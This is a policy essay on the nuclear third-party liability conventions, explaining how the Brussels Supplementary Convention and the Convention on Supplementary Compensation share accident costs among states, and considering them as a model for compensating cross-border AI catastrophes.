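# Sharing the Cost of an AI Catastrophe Among States: The Nuclear Liability Conventions as a Model

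## Nuclear liability law and the question it raises for AI

Nuclear liability law consists of the treaties and national statutes that determine who compensates the victims of a nuclear accident, up to what amount, and which court hears their claims. It concerns third-party liability, the duty to pay for harm to other people, their property and their surroundings rather than for the plant owner's own losses. Governments began writing this law in the 1950s, when they wanted civil nuclear power but an accident could cost more than a company could pay. Under two of the treaties, the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997, if an accident costs more than the plant's operator and its own government must cover, the other member states contribute public funds towards the rest.

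Artificial intelligence raises the same problem in a less clearly defined form. An AI system could do more damage than its developer can pay for, and do it in countries that had no part in building the system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks to the nuclear treaties, among other schemes, for ways to share such a loss. How well the treaties fit AI depends on the reasons behind each of their rules, and those reasons are quite specific to reactors and their insurers.

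### Why reactors got their own rules

Most legal systems already had rules for dangerous activities before the first power reactors. These rules often shifted the burden of proof, so that the defendant had to show it had taken care. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* why legislators thought such rules were inadequate for nuclear power. After a reactor accident, victims might face several possible defendants and be unable to tell which was liable. Whoever lost the case would face unlimited liability, which no insurer would cover in full. Suppliers were reluctant to deliver fuel and equipment while their own liability was undefined, and the governments of exporting countries feared claims over damage abroad.

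So from the beginning the law was meant both to compensate victims adequately and to spare the industry an "uncertain and potentially ruinous liability burden". The Nuclear Energy Agency, the nuclear arm of the OECD group of industrial countries, states both purposes in its overview *Nuclear liability*. Most of the rules are a compromise between them.

The regime is also deliberately limited to risks that ordinary law and the ordinary insurance market cannot handle. It excludes radioisotopes in finished form, such as those that hospitals and factories use, because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and ordinary insurers routinely cover them.

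### The shared principles

All the nuclear conventions and most national nuclear laws share a few principles. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry, lists China, South Korea and South Africa as countries that have adopted similar principles without joining any convention. These principles would apply, for example, if a faulty valve let radioactive material escape from a power plant and a dairy farmer some distance away lost the herd.

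Under strict liability, the farmer has to prove only that the release caused the loss, not that the operator, the company or body that runs the plant, was careless. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the oldest of the conventions, explains that nuclear technology is so complex that an outsider would struggle to prove negligence. It adds that the people in charge of a plant can take precautions, while the neighbours have no way to protect themselves. The operator has few defences. It is not liable for damage caused by war, civil war or insurrection, but it is liable for damage caused by a terrorist attack of any scale.

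Under a rule called channelling, nuclear liability law places all liability for an accident on the operator and bars claims against suppliers, builders and everyone else. A farmer harmed by an accident cannot sue the maker of a faulty valve, who would be an obvious defendant under ordinary product liability law. The main reason for the rule is that insurers will risk only a limited amount of money on any one reactor. If every supplier needed its own policy against the same accident, that money would be split among dozens of overlapping contracts. With one liable party, all of it backs a single policy. Channelling also saves victims from waiting years while companies sue one another over who was at fault.

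For the same reason, the operator has almost no right of recourse, which is the right to recover what it has paid from the party at fault. It has this right only where a written contract grants it or against an individual who caused the damage on purpose, and in the second case it cannot recover from that individual's employer. The drawback is that a careless supplier escapes liability. Tran recalls that Germany and Austria objected to this while the Paris Convention was being drafted, arguing that it put efficiency ahead of justice.

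National law may then cap what the operator owes. Without a cap, the IAEA argues, operators would find it very hard to insure themselves, and unlimited liability could ruin an operator without adding much to what victims receive. The treaties themselves set floors under the cap, and the floors vary a great deal:

- The Paris Convention requires at least €700 million for an ordinary plant.
- The original Vienna Convention requires $5 million, but in dollars tied to the gold price of 1963. The IAEA's expert group on liability put that at about $93 million in June 2007.
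- The revised Vienna Convention of 1997 requires 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), worth about $411 million in May 2020. The government may itself supply up to half of this sum.

Germany, Japan and Switzerland do not cap the operator's liability. Victims there can in principle claim against all of the operator's assets, though insurance covers only a fixed amount. By 2012 the same expert group saw a trend towards unlimited liability and urged states to set amounts well above the treaty minimums.

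A right to compensation is of little use to the farmer if the operator is bankrupt. The conventions therefore require operators to hold insurance or other financial security. If the insurer fails, the state where the plant stands (the installation state) must cover the shortfall, but only up to the operator's liability limit. This is the first use of public money under the conventions, and it only guarantees compensation that the operator already owes.

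Liability also ends after a time. Radiation can cause illness many years after exposure, so a short deadline would be unfair to the sick. But insurers cannot hold reserves forever against claims of unknown size, and proving that a particular accident caused a particular cancer gets harder each year. The original Vienna Convention set a ten-year limit for all claims. The Paris Convention and the revised Vienna Convention now allow thirty years for death and injury and ten for other damage. A shorter period of at least three years can run from the day the victim learns of both the damage and who is liable.

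Lastly, the courts of a single country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims. This is because the cap applies to all victims' compensation combined, and if courts in several countries each made awards, nobody could keep the total within the limit or divide it fairly. In return for giving up access to their own courts, foreign victims get equal treatment regardless of nationality or residence, and a judgment that every contracting party (state bound by the treaty) must enforce without reopening the case. During the negotiations of the 1990s, several states proposed an international tribunal or claims commission instead, because a major accident could overwhelm a national court, but they did not win general agreement.

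### How the treaties relate

Two base conventions set out these principles. Western European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960 under the organisation that became the OECD. The Vienna Convention, adopted under the IAEA in 1963, has largely the same content but was intended for states worldwide. A state normally belongs to only one of the two, and they were not linked for 25 years. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed that damage could cross many borders, states adopted the Joint Protocol of 1988. It extends the benefits of each convention to victims in states that belong to the other, provided both states have joined the protocol.

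The Brussels Supplementary Convention is open only to members of the Paris Convention and can remain in force only as long as that convention does. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is a free-standing treaty. Members of either base convention can join it, and so can a state that belongs to neither, if its national law follows the principles in the treaty's annex. Canada, India and the United States joined this way.

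These rules bind only states that share a treaty. Without one, each court applies its own rules on jurisdiction and governing law, and one country's channelling rule does not bind another country's courts. When the Fukushima Daiichi accident happened in 2011, Japan and the United States had no treaty relations on nuclear liability. Plaintiffs brought five suits in American courts against the Japanese operator and its suppliers, although Japanese law shielded the suppliers. Some of the plaintiffs were Japanese citizens with no connection to the United States. The last two suits did not end until May 2021.

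### Why states added public money

A cap backed by insurance gives victims a known sum but nothing beyond it, so if the damage is three times the cap, two thirds of it goes unpaid. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020) records that many members of the Paris Convention doubted whether operators' funds would be adequate and favoured adding an international system of public money. They adopted one within three years of the base convention. Under both supplements, the installation state first ensures that a larger national sum is available, and all the contracting parties together then add a further amount.

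A government contributes to these joint payments because it agreed to in advance, much as a member of a mutual insurance society does, and contributing is not an admission of fault. The base conventions regulate victims' claims against operators and leave open whether one state is responsible to another under general international law. Likewise, the Brussels money goes only to victims connected with states that have joined the scheme.

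The Nuclear Energy Agency concedes that in a catastrophe, claims may well exceed the compensation available under the Paris Convention, and it leaves it to each state to add more.

### The same problem with AI

The AI counterpart is an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from an AI system too large for its developer and the developer's insurers to pay for. The catastrophe is cross-border if the harm falls in more than one country. Tran sets a higher threshold for catastrophe, at consequences beyond the capacity of any single state. The lower threshold is more useful for comparison with nuclear law, because states contribute public money under the nuclear scheme when the operator's funds run out, long before any treasury is exhausted.

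A private insurance market is forming for small AI harms. For example, insurers have begun to pilot policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. But *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an AI Frontiers commentary (2026), argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI, the most capable current models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes insurers as pulling back from AI more generally.

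Victims bear some of the losses that neither the developer nor the insurer pays. Much of the rest falls on governments, which treat the injured, restore public services and prop up firms that would otherwise fail. AI also tends to spread these costs across several governments at once. As Tran points out, a single base model can underlie many products in different industries and countries, so one defect may surface in all of them. The data, computing, development and use of an AI system are also often spread across different jurisdictions.

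In a hypothetical case, a company in state A trains a model and sells access to it, and the model runs on servers in state B. Over one weekend, automated agents built on the model corrupt payment systems and hospital records in thirty states, causing $100 billion in losses. The company and its insurers can pay $20 billion.

Because a reactor stands in one place, the operator, the installation state and the court would already be settled under nuclear law. Here the developer is in A, the machines are in B, and the damage is nearly everywhere else, so more than one state could count as the installation state. The closest case in nuclear law is a shipment of nuclear material, for which the sender normally stays liable until another operator assumes liability by written contract or takes charge of the material. By analogy, the company in A would stay liable, and A would be its home state, meaning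 the state held answerable for that developer.

That works fairly well when one company keeps control of its model and rents the servers, but badly when the developer has released the model for anyone to download and alter. One of Tran's examples is a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot's advice harms someone, the American company's legal responsibility is unsettled. Tran thinks that choosing one party to bear all liability may be nearly infeasible in an industry this scattered.

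There are competing answers to who should pay the remaining $80 billion. One is that all states should pay jointly. Tran offers the nuclear supplements as a potential model for this but does not propose a particular design.

Another view is that developers should pay the full cost, however large. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a template bill for American states that makes a frontier developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading companies share liability for what one of them cannot pay, partly in the hope that they would then monitor each other.

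A third answer is for the home state to back its developers financially. CSIS recommends that the United States Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability statute. If countries adopted this as a rule between them, state A would have to use public money to cover losses in thirty other states.

The nuclear supplements combine these three in order, with the operator paying first, the installation state next and everyone else last. Much of the dispute over AI is therefore about where in that order payment should stop. The remaining option, which is the current position for AI, is to have no standing treaty and let governments decide whether to pay after the damage is done.

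## The Brussels Supplementary Convention and its three tiers

Thirteen European states belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability*, four of them (Denmark, Germany, Italy and Norway) have no nuclear power plant in operation. The treaty's present rules come from the *Protocol to Amend the Convention of 31 January 1963* (2004), which did not enter into force until January 2022.

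### Who pays up to what amount

The members promise up to €1.5 billion for the victims of any one accident. The money comes in three tiers, or layers of compensation, each with its own source:

- The first tier is the operator's liability under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million for an ordinary plant. The operator's insurance or other security pays it.
- The second tier runs from that amount up to €1.2 billion. The installation state pays it from public funds.
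- The third tier is a further €300 million of public money, which all the contracting parties pay jointly.

Suppose an accident at a French power plant causes €1.4 billion of damage. The operator's insurer pays €700 million and France pays €500 million as the installation state. The convention's thirteen members, including France, share the remaining €200 million.

In other countries the second tier may cost the government nothing. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists the operator's liability for a power plant as €1.2 billion in Belgium and the Netherlands and €700 million in France. A Belgian operator's insurance therefore covers the first two tiers, and the Belgian state pays for them only if that insurance fails. But for low-risk installations, the Paris Convention accepts a liability of as little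 as €70 million, and the state has to cover everything between that amount and €1.2 billion.

National law can arrange this in two ways. It can make the operator liable for the full €1.5 billion and treat the public money as cover for that liability, or it can cap the operator's liability at a lower amount and provide the public money separately. The same rules apply to a victim's claim either way. But if the operator is liable for the full sum, nobody can enforce the top €300 million against it until the other states have provided the money.

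The amounts used to be much smaller. The 1982 version, in the OECD's *Convention of 31 January 1963 Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2018), states them in SDRs. Belgian official Roland Dussart Desart's article on the 2004 changes, *The Reform of the Paris Convention* (2005), converts them at €1.20 to the SDR.

| Tier | Source | 1982 version | 2004 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Operator | At least SDR 5 million (€6 million) | At least €700 million |
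| Second | Installation state | Up to SDR 175 million (€210 million) | Up to €1.2 billion |
| Third | All parties jointly | Up to SDR 300 million (€360 million) | Up to €1.5 billion |

The total roughly quadrupled, but the third tier, which the parties fund jointly, only doubled, from about €150 million to €300 million. Its share of the total fell from about 40% to 20%, so most of the increase fell on operators and their own governments. Dussart Desart attributes this partly to the new formula for dividing the third tier, which left the party with the most nuclear installations paying almost 40% of it. That party would have paid a large share of any increase in the joint money.

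### Why the third tier opens at €1.2 billion

Under the 1982 version, no state had to provide public money while any of the operator's own cover remained. This put countries with demanding liability laws at a disadvantage. Germany puts no limit on its operators' liability and requires €2.5 billion of financial security for a power plant. Taken literally, the old rule would have kept the joint money from victims of a German accident until the operator's far larger cover had run out, while Germany would have gone on contributing to compensation for accidents in countries that required much less of their operators.

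The members worked around this for years. Dussart Desart recalls long debates in the Nuclear Energy Agency's expert group, which ended in recommendations that departed somewhat from the treaty text so that Germany could still draw on the third tier. The 2004 protocol resolved the problem by opening the third tier once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator has cover left or is liable without limit. In its commentary, the Nuclear Energy Agency explains that this avoids "penalising" states that demand more cover than the minimum.

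If an accident causes €2 billion of damage in a state that requires €2.5 billion of security, the operator's security pays the first €1.2 billion, the members jointly pay the next €300 million, and the operator's security pays the remaining €500 million. Taxpayers in other countries therefore contribute while a private insurer still has money. The convention's rule that the operator pays before everyone else strictly holds only up to €1.2 billion.

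This is hard to defend if the aim is to make the industry pay as much as it can. But it protects a government's incentive to be strict with its own industry. Under the old rule, each extra euro of cover a government required above the threshold postponed the help its citizens would get from abroad.

### The contribution key

A contribution key is the formula that sets each state's share of a joint payment. The Brussels key divides 35% of the third tier (€105 million) in proportion to the members' gross domestic products. It divides the other 65% (€195 million) in proportion to the thermal power of their reactors, which is the amount of heat that each reactor's licence allows it to produce. For any one state:

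contribution = €300 million × (0.35 × share of GDP + 0.65 × share of thermal power)

Both shares are fractions of the members' combined total. If the treaty had only three members, the sums might look like this:

| State | Share of GDP | Share of thermal power | GDP part | Thermal part | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | €52.5 million | €136.5 million | €189 million |
| B | 30% | 30% | €31.5 million | €58.5 million | €90 million |
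| C | 20% | 0% | €21 million | €0 | €21 million |

These contributions are the same wherever the accident happens. If one of B's reactors fails, A still pays more than twice as much into the third tier as B does. B meets its special responsibility for its own reactor by paying the second tier alone.

The 1982 key gave the two factors equal weight and used gross national product instead of GDP. On the same figures, A would have paid €180 million, B €90 million and C €30 million. Under the new weights, C, which has no reactors, pays €9 million less, and A, which has the most, pays €9 million more.

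The Nuclear Energy Agency explains the heavier weight on reactors as an adapted form of the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever creates a risk bears its cost. It considers thermal power an appropriate measure of the risk from all of a country's nuclear installations. The GDP part reflects ability to pay. It is also why states without nuclear power contribute at all, which the agency describes as an act of solidarity with states that have it. The agency also admits that the formula was a compromise.

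Dussart Desart thinks "polluter pays" fits only in part, because the money comes from taxpayers rather than plant owners. He suggests that "the licence-giver pays" would be more accurate, which seems right because a government owes most of its contribution for allowing reactors on its territory, whether or not it owns them.

Thermal power is a crude measure of risk. The formula leaves out a reactor's age, design and safety record, and the number of people living nearby. It also counts only reactors, so a plant that reprocesses spent fuel adds nothing to its country's contribution, even though an accident there could draw on the third tier. But thermal power is easy for other governments to check. Each member deposits a list of its peaceful nuclear installations with the Belgian government, which keeps the treaty's records, and the member has to report any change. The other members have three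 months to object.

The protocol also fixes the dates for the calculation. It uses the GDP figures that the OECD publishes for the year before the accident and the thermal power shown on the lists on the day of the accident. A reactor counts from the moment it first sustains a chain reaction until the operator has permanently removed all the fuel from the core and stored it safely, so a country that shuts down its reactors does not immediately stop owing this part of the contribution. These rules would leave governments little to negotiate about who owes what after an accident. An AI version of the key would need a substitute for thermal power that is equally easy to check.

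### What happens when a state joins

Under the original treaty, the third tier was a fixed sum. Each new member took over part of it, so existing members paid less and had a selfish reason to recruit. But the same sum then had to cover more reactors and more potential victims.

Article 12bis, which the 2004 protocol added, makes the tier grow instead. The calculation resembles the ordinary key, but it compares the newcomer with the existing members' total and leaves the newcomer itself out of that total. Suppose state D has no reactors and a GDP equal to 10% of the combined GDP of A, B and C. It adds:

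€300 million × 0.35 × 10% = €10.5 million

The third tier rises to €310.5 million. Under the rule as the Nuclear Energy Agency explains it, D's money is added to the €300 million that the existing members continue to pay, so no other member pays less. If the tier were fixed, A's contribution would have fallen from €189 million to about €184 million when D joined, and victims would have received nothing extra.

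A newcomer with reactors adds much more. If its GDP equalled 20% of the existing total and its thermal power 40%, it would add €21 million for GDP and €78 million for thermal power, or €99 million in all. This is fair to the other members, who take on a share of the risk from its reactors.

Dussart Desart expected the new rule to make little financial difference unless many nuclear states joined, but he considered it much more satisfactory politically. Nobody could now suspect the members of recruiting other states to reduce their own contributions. Accession still requires the consent of every existing member.

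### Who may claim

The second and third tiers cover only damage with a link to a member, including damage on its territory, damage at sea to its nationals, ships and aircraft, and damage connected with natural resources in its economic zone. The installation must also be used for peaceful purposes. The other members owe nothing after an accident at a military site, but each government has declared that it would provide at least €1.5 billion for an accident at one of its own military sites, without discriminating among the members' nationals.

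Unlike the Brussels Convention, the Paris Convention has also protected people in non-member states without nuclear installations since the 2004 reforms. Luxembourg, for example, belongs to neither treaty and has no reactors. A Luxembourg farmer who lost a herd after an accident in France could claim on the first €700 million, but not on the €800 million that the Brussels Convention adds. The Nuclear Energy Agency justifies the difference on the grounds that the additional money comes from taxpayers in states that agreed to take part.

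Payments to victims outside the scheme still affect the contributors, because each one uses up part of the first tier and makes public money due sooner. A member may extend the Paris Convention's protection further under its own law, but the other members owe contributions towards the extra damage only if they have consented to the extension.

The location of the court can also exclude people whose governments belong to the scheme. The Brussels convention applies only if the courts of a member state have jurisdiction, and jurisdiction normally belongs to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Portugal belongs to the Paris Convention but not to the Brussels one. If a shipment from a French operator had an accident in Portugal and the contamination reached Spain, a Portuguese court would hear the claims, and the Spanish victims would get no money from the Brussels scheme. The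 Nuclear Energy Agency calls such a case highly unlikely and defends the rule, arguing that without it, courts outside the scheme could commit the members' public funds.

### How the money is called in

The members of the Brussels convention have promised to pay after an accident rather than keep a joint reserve. Dussart Desart contrasts this with the international funds for oil spills, which governments and courts draw on regularly. No accident had triggered the Paris or Brussels conventions when he wrote in 2005, and he thought it would be counterproductive to tie up capital for decades and build an organisation to manage it.

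The state whose courts have jurisdiction runs the whole process. It must inform the other members as soon as the damage seems likely to exceed €1.2 billion. The members must then agree "without delay" on how to transfer the money. Only the state with jurisdiction may request the contributions and pay them out. It uses its own national procedure and can send the money to victims directly or through the operator or its insurer. Victims bring a single claim whatever the source of the funds. If a court awards interest and legal costs on third-tier compensation, the members pay these jointly in addition to the €300 million.

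The process differs slightly when an accident happens in transit. If a Swedish operator's shipment has an accident in Denmark, a Danish court hears the claims and Denmark advances the second tier so that victims do not have to wait for Sweden. Sweden then reimburses Denmark. In return, Denmark must consult Sweden about the rules for compensation and let it take part in court proceedings and settlement talks.

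The contributing states have much less control. They must recognise settlements that the state with jurisdiction makes under its national law, and judgments against the funds are enforceable in all their territories. This speeds up payment, but it requires the members to trust one another's courts. A government might be tempted to approve generous claims once foreign taxpayers are paying, though the fixed size of the third tier limits how much those taxpayers could owe.

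Under the protocol, contributions fall due once compensation reaches the threshold, but there is no set number of days for payment. If members disagree about what they owe, they first negotiate for six months. If that fails, all the parties meet to help them settle, and if the dispute is still unsettled after another three months, either side can take it to the European Nuclear Energy Tribunal. A state that withdraws remains liable for accidents that happened before its withdrawal, according to the consolidated treaty text in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022).

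### Getting money back from those at fault

States that have paid can rarely recover anything because, like the operator, they have recourse only against deliberate wrongdoers or under a written contract. The state with jurisdiction brings the claim on behalf of all the contributors. In the earlier example, state C could recover at most the €21 million it had paid.

The 1982 version went further by allowing national law to recover public money from an operator that was at fault. The 2004 version dropped that provision, so under the convention the contributing states have no claim against an operator for carelessness alone. The drafters had good reason to protect victims from arguments about fault, but it is less clear why a negligent operator should also be protected after the victims have been paid. Anyone adapting the treaty to AI might prefer the 1982 text.

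### When the money runs short

In principle, victims within the treaty's scope have a right to full compensation under national law. If the damage exceeds €1.5 billion, or seems likely to, the state may set fair criteria for dividing the available money. With €3 billion of valid claims, for example, it could pay every claimant 50 cents per euro. The Nuclear Energy Agency also mentions setting fixed amounts for particular kinds of damage or giving some claims priority. The criteria may not discriminate by nationality, domicile or residence. If the state sets no criteria, the court divides the money according to its national law.

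The Paris and Brussels conventions do not require a state to pay the injured before the owners of damaged property. The revised Vienna Convention gives priority to claims for death and injury, and negotiators considered copying this rule into the Paris Convention. Some governments objected that it would violate constitutional guarantees of equality. Others did not want to hold back money for illnesses that might appear only decades later, or worried about how the rule would affect when money from the Brussels tiers became available.

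A few states have more than €1.5 billion in cover because their operators carry more insurance or face unlimited liability. These states may attach conditions to the surplus, such as paying foreign victims only if the victims' own country offers as much. When the members adopted the 2004 protocol, they recommended that no member apply such conditions to countries that offer an equivalent amount or have no nuclear installations. Victims from a nuclear country with low cover can still be denied the surplus, which gives their government some reason to raise its cover.

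### Agreements with outsiders

Under Article 15, a member may agree with a non-member state to compensate damage there from public funds, provided it tells the other members. If money runs short and the agreement is no more generous than the treaty, losses in the non-member state may count towards the total damage. Unless the other members consent, the agreement cannot change what they owe in the second and third tiers, so the member that signs it bears the extra cost alone. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, no state has ever used this option.

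The 2004 protocol also allows members to use their third-tier money to meet obligations under another similar treaty, but only if they all join that treaty. The drafters had the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in mind. Dussart Desart thought this made sense only if that convention first attracted many other states with large numbers of reactors. Otherwise the Brussels members would expose their public money to claims from more countries without getting much in return.

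## The Convention on Supplementary Compensation and its international fund

The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which the Brussels drafters had in mind, is open to states worldwide and has two layers instead of three. First, the installation state ensures that at least SDR 300 million, the national compensation amount, is available for victims. If the damage exceeds that amount, all the contracting parties add public money according to a formula. Lawyers call these contributions the international fund, although it contains no money until an accident happens.

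Under the 1997 convention, states contribute a set amount for each megawatt of their reactor capacity, so the size of the fund depends on which states have joined by the day of the accident. The Brussels members instead agreed on a total of €300 million and then on how to share the cost.

The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) lets the installation state decide how to fund the national compensation amount. The money can come from the operator's insurance, a pool of operators, an agreement with neighbouring countries or the treasury. For example, a state that belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention may limit an operator's liability to SDR 150 million and supply the other SDR 150 million itself.

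The fund covers damage in member states and, under certain conditions, at sea. On land, the victim's nationality makes no difference. A visitor from a non-member country who is injured in a member state can claim on the fund, but a member state's citizen who is injured in a non-member country cannot.

### Why the Brussels scheme was hard to copy

The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention in 1963 asked for a study of a worldwide fund, but the committee responsible held six series of meetings over the next 24 years without producing a scheme.

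Chernobyl revived debate over nuclear liability, and one proposal was a treaty making states themselves liable for nuclear damage abroad. According to the IAEA's commentary, several delegations doubted that international law contained any such regime, and they argued that a worldwide version of the Brussels scheme would make a state liability regime unnecessary. The shared fund was therefore partly a way to avoid settling whether a state must pay for the harm its reactors do to other countries, and the finished treaty leaves that question open.

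Most delegations wanted countries without reactors to join the Brussels scheme, but those countries had reason to dislike it. The worst damage from a reactor accident usually falls in the country where the reactor stands, so they would mostly have been paying to compensate people in countries that had chosen to build reactors. The exceptions were accidents close to a border or during transport.

The other group was nuclear states with high safety standards, which might not want to pay for accidents at less careful operators' plants. The IAEA writes that solidarity among nuclear states was widely thought to require "comparable levels of nuclear safety".

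The negotiators answered the first group by reserving half of the fund for damage abroad. Their answer to the second group was weaker. A state with a nuclear installation must belong to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety before it can join the compensation convention, but its contribution to the fund does not depend on how safe its reactors are.

### The contribution key

Each state's contribution has two parts:

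first part = 300 SDR × the state's thermal power in megawatts

second part = 10% of all the members' first parts × (the state's UN rate ÷ all the members' UN rates)

The UN rate of assessment is the percentage of the UN's regular budget that a country must pay, which depends mainly on its national income. It measures ability to pay, as GDP does in the Brussels key, but ability to pay counts for much less here. Reactor capacity determines ten elevenths of the total, or about 91%, compared with 65% under Brussels. Countries with nuclear power also tend to have high UN rates, so they pay most of the second part too. *The Compensation Convention*, an article on the US Department of Energy's website, puts their combined share at more than 98%.

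The key counts research reactors as well as power plants. Like the Brussels key, it leaves out reprocessing plants, although some delegations wanted to include them. The IAEA keeps the list of reactors, and members can challenge the list much as they can under Brussels.

If the members have 500,000 megawatts between them, the first parts of their contributions add up to SDR 150 million. The second parts add 10% of that, or SDR 15 million, for a total fund of SDR 165 million.

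The chairman of the negotiating committee first proposed a price of 350 SDR per megawatt, aiming for a fund of at least SDR 300 million with a realistic number of early members. A number of delegations thought this was too high, so he lowered it to 300. At 350 SDR, the same 500,000 megawatts would have produced SDR 192.5 million. At the lower price, the members need about 910,000 megawatts to reach SDR 300 million, instead of about 780,000.

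The treaty does not adjust its compensation amounts for inflation, and raising them is difficult. Even under the simplified procedure for changing the amounts, one vote against a proposal defeats it. If nobody votes against it, it still fails unless every member accepts it within 36 months.

### The cap

The negotiators considered American participation essential to making the fund large enough. But while the treaty had few other members, the United States would have had to supply most of the money. The treaty therefore caps each state's share of the formula total at its UN assessment rate plus eight percentage points.

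Suppose that the 500,000 megawatts belong to one large member and five smaller ones of equal size:

| | Large member | Each of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 300,000 MW | 40,000 MW |
| UN rate | 22% | 4.4% |
| First part | SDR 90 million | SDR 12 million |
| Second part | SDR 7.5 million | SDR 1.5 million |
| Total under the formula | SDR 97.5 million | SDR 13.5 million |
| Cap | 30%, or SDR 49.5 million | 12.4%, or SDR 20.5 million |
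| Contribution | SDR 49.5 million | SDR 13.5 million |

The large member has half of the combined UN rates, so it owes half of the SDR 15 million. Its full contribution would be SDR 97.5 million, but the cap reduces this to SDR 49.5 million. The other members do not make up the SDR 48 million difference, so the fund shrinks from SDR 165 million to SDR 117 million and the victims bear the loss.

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, defends this trade. The department judged a somewhat smaller fund acceptable because the major nuclear countries would probably not ratify if they faced a disproportionate bill in the early years. It says the cap limits the American share of the fund to a third, based on a UN rate of 25% at the time. The real share is larger, because the percentage applies to what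 the fund would be without the cap. In the example, the large member's cap is 30%, but it supplies 42% of the money that victims receive.

The cap does not apply if the large member is the installation state. That state then pays the full SDR 97.5 million, and the fund returns to SDR 165 million. Belgium, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal secured this exception at the 1997 conference. Before the conference, the cap was one of two issues that kept the negotiating committee from finishing its last session on time. The committee needed a resumed session to choose among four options and agree on a text.

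The cap rises as membership grows. When the members' combined capacity reaches 625,000 megawatts ("units" in the treaty), each state's cap rises by one percentage point, and it rises by another point for every further 75,000. If capacity in the example doubled to one million megawatts, the large member's cap would rise from 30% to 36%, or SDR 118.8 million. If its share of the combined UN rates also fell to a quarter, it would again owe SDR 97.5 million under the formula, but this would now be below its cap, so it would pay in full. Provided no other member reached its cap, the fund would be SDR 330 million, nearly three times as large as before.

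This gives a capped state a financial reason not to want new members. If a sixth small member with 40,000 megawatts joined the original group, the formula total would rise to SDR 178.2 million and the large member's cap to about SDR 53.5 million, so the large member would pay SDR 4 million more. Under Brussels, a new member leaves the others' contributions unchanged.

### How large the fund is now

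When Britain was preparing to join, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) estimated the fund at about £120 million per accident, of which Britain would pay about £6.6 million. At the exchange rate the department used a year later, £120 million is roughly SDR 113 million.

The estimate probably allows for the cap. The treaty could not enter into force until its members had at least 400,000 megawatts of capacity, and that much alone would produce SDR 132 million without a cap. An accident in the United States would probably release a larger fund than one in any other member state, because the United States would then have to pay its full contribution.

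Even so, the fund is far smaller than its designers hoped. The IAEA's figure of about SDR 300 million assumes that most nuclear states join, and with twelve parties the fund stands at little more than a third of that. The fund is also less than half the size of the Brussels third tier. The IAEA's web page *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* links to a calculator that estimates what different combinations of members would pay, but after a real accident the states have to apply the formula themselves.

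### Should states without reactors pay?

As late as the 1997 conference, New Zealand proposed that states with no reactors should pay nothing into the fund. It insisted on a roll-call vote and lost 19 to 18, with 21 abstentions. The treaty exempts a state without reactors only if it also pays its UN dues at the minimum rate. The U.S. Department of State says this exemption is meant to make joining easier for very small developing countries, such as Pacific island nations.

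Little money was at stake. If a state with no reactors and a UN rate of 0.3% joined the six members in the example, it would owe about SDR 100,000 per accident. Its payment would slightly reduce what the others owed without increasing the formula total, which depends only on reactors. The dispute was mainly about whether a country that had decided against nuclear power should owe anything.

New Zealand's position prevailed on 13 January 2026, when the parties adopted by consensus an amendment that exempts every state without reactors from contributing. The preamble calls this a "more equitable allocation" of the burden and describes these states' participation as necessary for a global regime (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 2026). The Embassy of Ghana's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on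 Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* attributes low African membership to the duty to contribute. Ghana, Benin and Morocco are the only African states that have joined.

The change costs the fund almost nothing at present. Only two members, Benin and Montenegro, have no reactor capacity, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) puts the lost contributions at SDR 3,756, or about £4,000. The loss could grow a little if richer countries without reactors joined. The formula, as worded, would still count their UN rates in the members' total, so nobody would pay the share they were excused from paying. A new member with no reactors and a UN rate of 4.4% would reduce the fund in the example by about SDR 1 million, or just under 1%.

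In return, the nuclear states get new members that accept channelling and the rule that one country's courts hear all the claims. The British ministry expects wider membership to reduce the number of claims outside these rules and to reassure companies that export nuclear technology. At a few thousand pounds, the exemption therefore looks like a good bargain for nuclear exporters, but it gives up the solidarity on which the Brussels key relies.

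The old rule applies until every party has ratified the amendment. The British ministry expects this to happen quickly, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (July 2026) calls the date "unpredictable".

### Half the fund for damage abroad

The United States first suggested using the joint money only for transboundary damage, meaning damage outside the installation state. Both nuclear and non-nuclear states liked the idea, but some nuclear states firmly opposed it. They argued that nuclear law forbids discrimination among victims, and that favouring foreign victims might violate their constitutions. Others replied that the rule against discrimination governs the operator's liability and need not apply to extra public money.

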